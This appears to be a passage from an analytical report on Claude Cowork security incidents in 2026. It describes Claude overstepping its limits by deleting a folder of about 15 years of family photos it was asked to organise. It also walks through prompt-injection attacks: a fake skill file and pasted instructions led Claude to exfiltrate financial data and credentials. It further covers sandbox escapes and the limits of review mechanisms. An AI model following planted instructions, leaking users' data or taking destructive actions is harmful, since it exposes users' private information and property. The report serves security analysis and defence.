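PromptArmor connected Cowork to a folder of property documents and uploaded a document that looked like a skill (one of Cowork's instruction files) but contained hidden instructions. When the user asked Claude to apply the skill, Claude followed the hidden instructions and sent a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account without needing anyone's approval. The estimate contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

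The destination was Anthropic's API, which was on the approved list because Cowork needed it to work. The controls checked where the file was going but not whose account would receive it.

PromptArmor carried out this attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test with a different document, PromptArmor got Opus 4.5 to send customer records through the same vulnerability. It didn't report how many attempts it needed, so its tests don't establish a success rate.

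The flaw was older than Cowork. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in the Claude chatbot, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that after PromptArmor published its demonstration, Anthropic promised to update the virtual machine.

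Anthropic described the repair in May. The proxy now accepts a request to the API only if it carries the session's own token, and rejects any key an attacker supplies. Anthropic didn't name PromptArmor, but it described the same attack. The proxy has to decrypt a request to check its token, which would explain why Pluto Security found the proxy decrypting traffic only to Anthropic's API. If so, the repair was probably in place by March.

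The theft happened two months before screen control launched and didn't involve the screen. But it showed that Claude could mistake a document's instructions for its user's and hand over private files. The same thing could happen while Claude is using an app. The repair affects only requests from the virtual machine to Anthropic, so it wouldn't stop Claude from sending the loan estimate through Mail.

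### Two attacks in February

Anthropic tested another route on its own staff in February. A researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt's setup steps included instructions to read the employee's cloud login details and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the details 24 times.

Claude's training did little to prevent the theft because the employee had pasted in the instructions, so they came from the person Claude was supposed to obey. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped it. Those limits are much weaker for screen control. A subscriber who pastes a stranger's prompt into Cowork and approves access to Mail and Finder could be exposed to the same kind of theft.

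The other February case concerned extensions to the Claude desktop app. *10K Claude Desktop Users Exposed by Zero-Click Vulnerability* (Underhill, 2026) reported LayerX researchers' finding that a single malicious Google Calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on the computer. Extensions run with the same permissions as the owner's other programs, so an owner who leaves screen control off can still give Claude a dangerous amount of access by installing one.

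### The lost family photographs

The best-known accident with Cowork also happened in February. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. AI Incident Database's *Nick Davidov* page dates the loss to 7 February. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reported that more than 15,000 photographs were lost.

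Davidov had agreed to let Claude remove temporary Office files, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude explained that its script had deleted what it "thought was a separate empty folder", but the folder held the photographs.

The command skipped the Trash, there was no Time Machine backup, and iCloud had already synced the deletion. Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he used it to restore the photographs. He could not have done so if the family had noticed the loss two months later.

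The evidence is Davidov's account and the screenshot, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* describes the deletion as alleged. The story is believable, though, because the mistake is common in scripts. The virtual machine couldn't have prevented such a deletion, since Claude needed access to the real folder to organise it.

In May, Anthropic described a way to connect a folder so that Claude can read and change files but not delete them. Connecting the folder this way would have stopped this command. Cowork now shows a prompt before permanent deletions, but the prompt might not have stopped it, because Davidov had already approved one deletion and might have approved another that looked like part of the same clean-up.

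The loss of the family's photographs is evidence that Claude can misjudge what a folder contains, a mistake it could also make with a mouse. The accident isn't evidence of how well Claude clicks, because Claude deleted the photographs with a script. With screen control, Claude would probably have dragged the folder to the Trash, where the family could have found it. But it could also have emptied the Trash without triggering Cowork's deletion prompt.

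### Ways around the virtual machine

Researchers published three weaknesses in the virtual machine during the summer. Two of them required an attacker to already be running a program on the computer.

The first weakness was in the Mac app, which didn't check whether somebody had altered the virtual machine's disk image before starting it, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*. AHA!, the group that disclosed the flaw, says in its advisory *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) that it told Anthropic on 3 May, received no response and published on 23 June. An attacker would have needed to be able to run programs as the Mac's owner, which already gives access to many of the owner's files, so the main gain would have been a place to hide. The second weakness was in the Windows version. Anthropic rejected it as a security issue because it had the same requirement, SC Media's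 *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reported.

The third was more serious because it began with an ordinary Cowork session. In July, the security company Accomplish AI connected one folder, sent Claude a short message, and watched it leave the virtual machine and read and write files elsewhere on the Mac without a permission prompt. Lovejoy (2026), in *Claude Cowork escaped sandbox on Mac, had full access to all files*, reported that about half a million Mac users had been at risk. That figure counts everyone whose sessions had the weakness, whether or not they lost files.

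The demonstration relied partly on a known Linux flaw that the Linux developers had fixed in June. Accomplish AI also advised sharing only the connected folders with the virtual machine instead of the Mac's whole disk, according to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*. Anthropic had written in May that only the chosen folder and Claude's own settings were visible inside the virtual machine, but it was describing Cowork's first version, and a later version may have shared more.

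Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, according to a Hacker News article quoted in Wynne's *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork*. The latest version of Cowork avoided the problem by running tasks in the cloud by default, but people who still ran them on their Macs remained at risk.

Pluto Security's guide had called the virtual machine "solid" for keeping Cowork away from the rest of the computer. After July, that judgement looks too generous, because somebody found a way out of the virtual machine. The researchers were right that the isolation was strong and that Cowork had few restrictions inside it.

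### From the Mac to Anthropic's servers

The virtual machine's job changed twice during 2026. At first, it ran both the code Claude wrote and the agent loop, the program that passes requests and results between Claude and its tools. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, so Anthropic moved the loop onto the Mac. The virtual machine then ran only code and commands. In October, Anthropic moved new tasks on individual plans to its own servers.

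| | January 2026 | Mid-2026 | New tasks since 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Virtual machine on the Mac | The Mac | Anthropic's servers |
| Claude's code and commands | Virtual machine on the Mac | Virtual machine on the Mac | Isolated environment on Anthropic's servers |
| Screen control | Not yet available | The Mac's real desktop | The Mac's real desktop |

Anthropic considered the first move a minor change for security because the virtual machine still confined the code. But Claude's ordinary reading and writing of files now happened on the Mac, where the app's own permission checks had to keep it within the connected folders, so an error in those checks could have more serious consequences than before.

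The October move better protects the Mac from code that Claude runs, because a script that escapes its environment now reaches part of Anthropic's systems instead of the owner's disk. Claude can still change files in connected folders through the desktop app, and the contents of any local file it opens go to Anthropic's servers for processing. Tasks that subscribers started on their computers before 6 October continue to run there.

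Screen control still acts on the real desktop and isn't limited to the connected folders, so it has become more of an exception.

Anthropic has added a reviewer program to Cowork's automatic approval mode that may help by examining actions before they run. When Claude uses the computer, the reviewer can access the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy of it. But screen control lacks the permission checks on Cowork's other tools, so it isn't clear how many clicks the reviewer examines.

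### Accidents with screen control

These cases concerned files, extensions, pasted instructions and the virtual machine. None involved Claude clicking or typing on a Mac's desktop, and the January and February cases came before Anthropic released screen control. Screen control may still have caused accidents, and an accident might never become public for several reasons.

First, small mistakes are hard to recognise. If Claude moves a calendar appointment or sends a message to the wrong colleague, the owner may assume they did it themselves. Even an owner who suspects Claude may struggle to prove it, because the app registers Claude's clicks the same way as the owner's. Davidov, by contrast, had a missing folder and a written admission from Claude as evidence.

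Companies are also more likely than individuals to investigate an incident, but company plans don't include screen control. An individual who loses an afternoon's work will probably restore a backup and complain to a friend. Davidov's accident became news partly because the loss was upsetting and he described it publicly.

The number of accidents reveals little about the risk without the number of times people used the feature. If careful observers had watched 3,000 sessions and seen no serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. Public reports don't come from careful observers, and they leave out the sessions that went well. Anthropic is better placed to count both sessions and accidents, since it receives Claude's requests and could ask a sample of subscribers whether they got the results they wanted.
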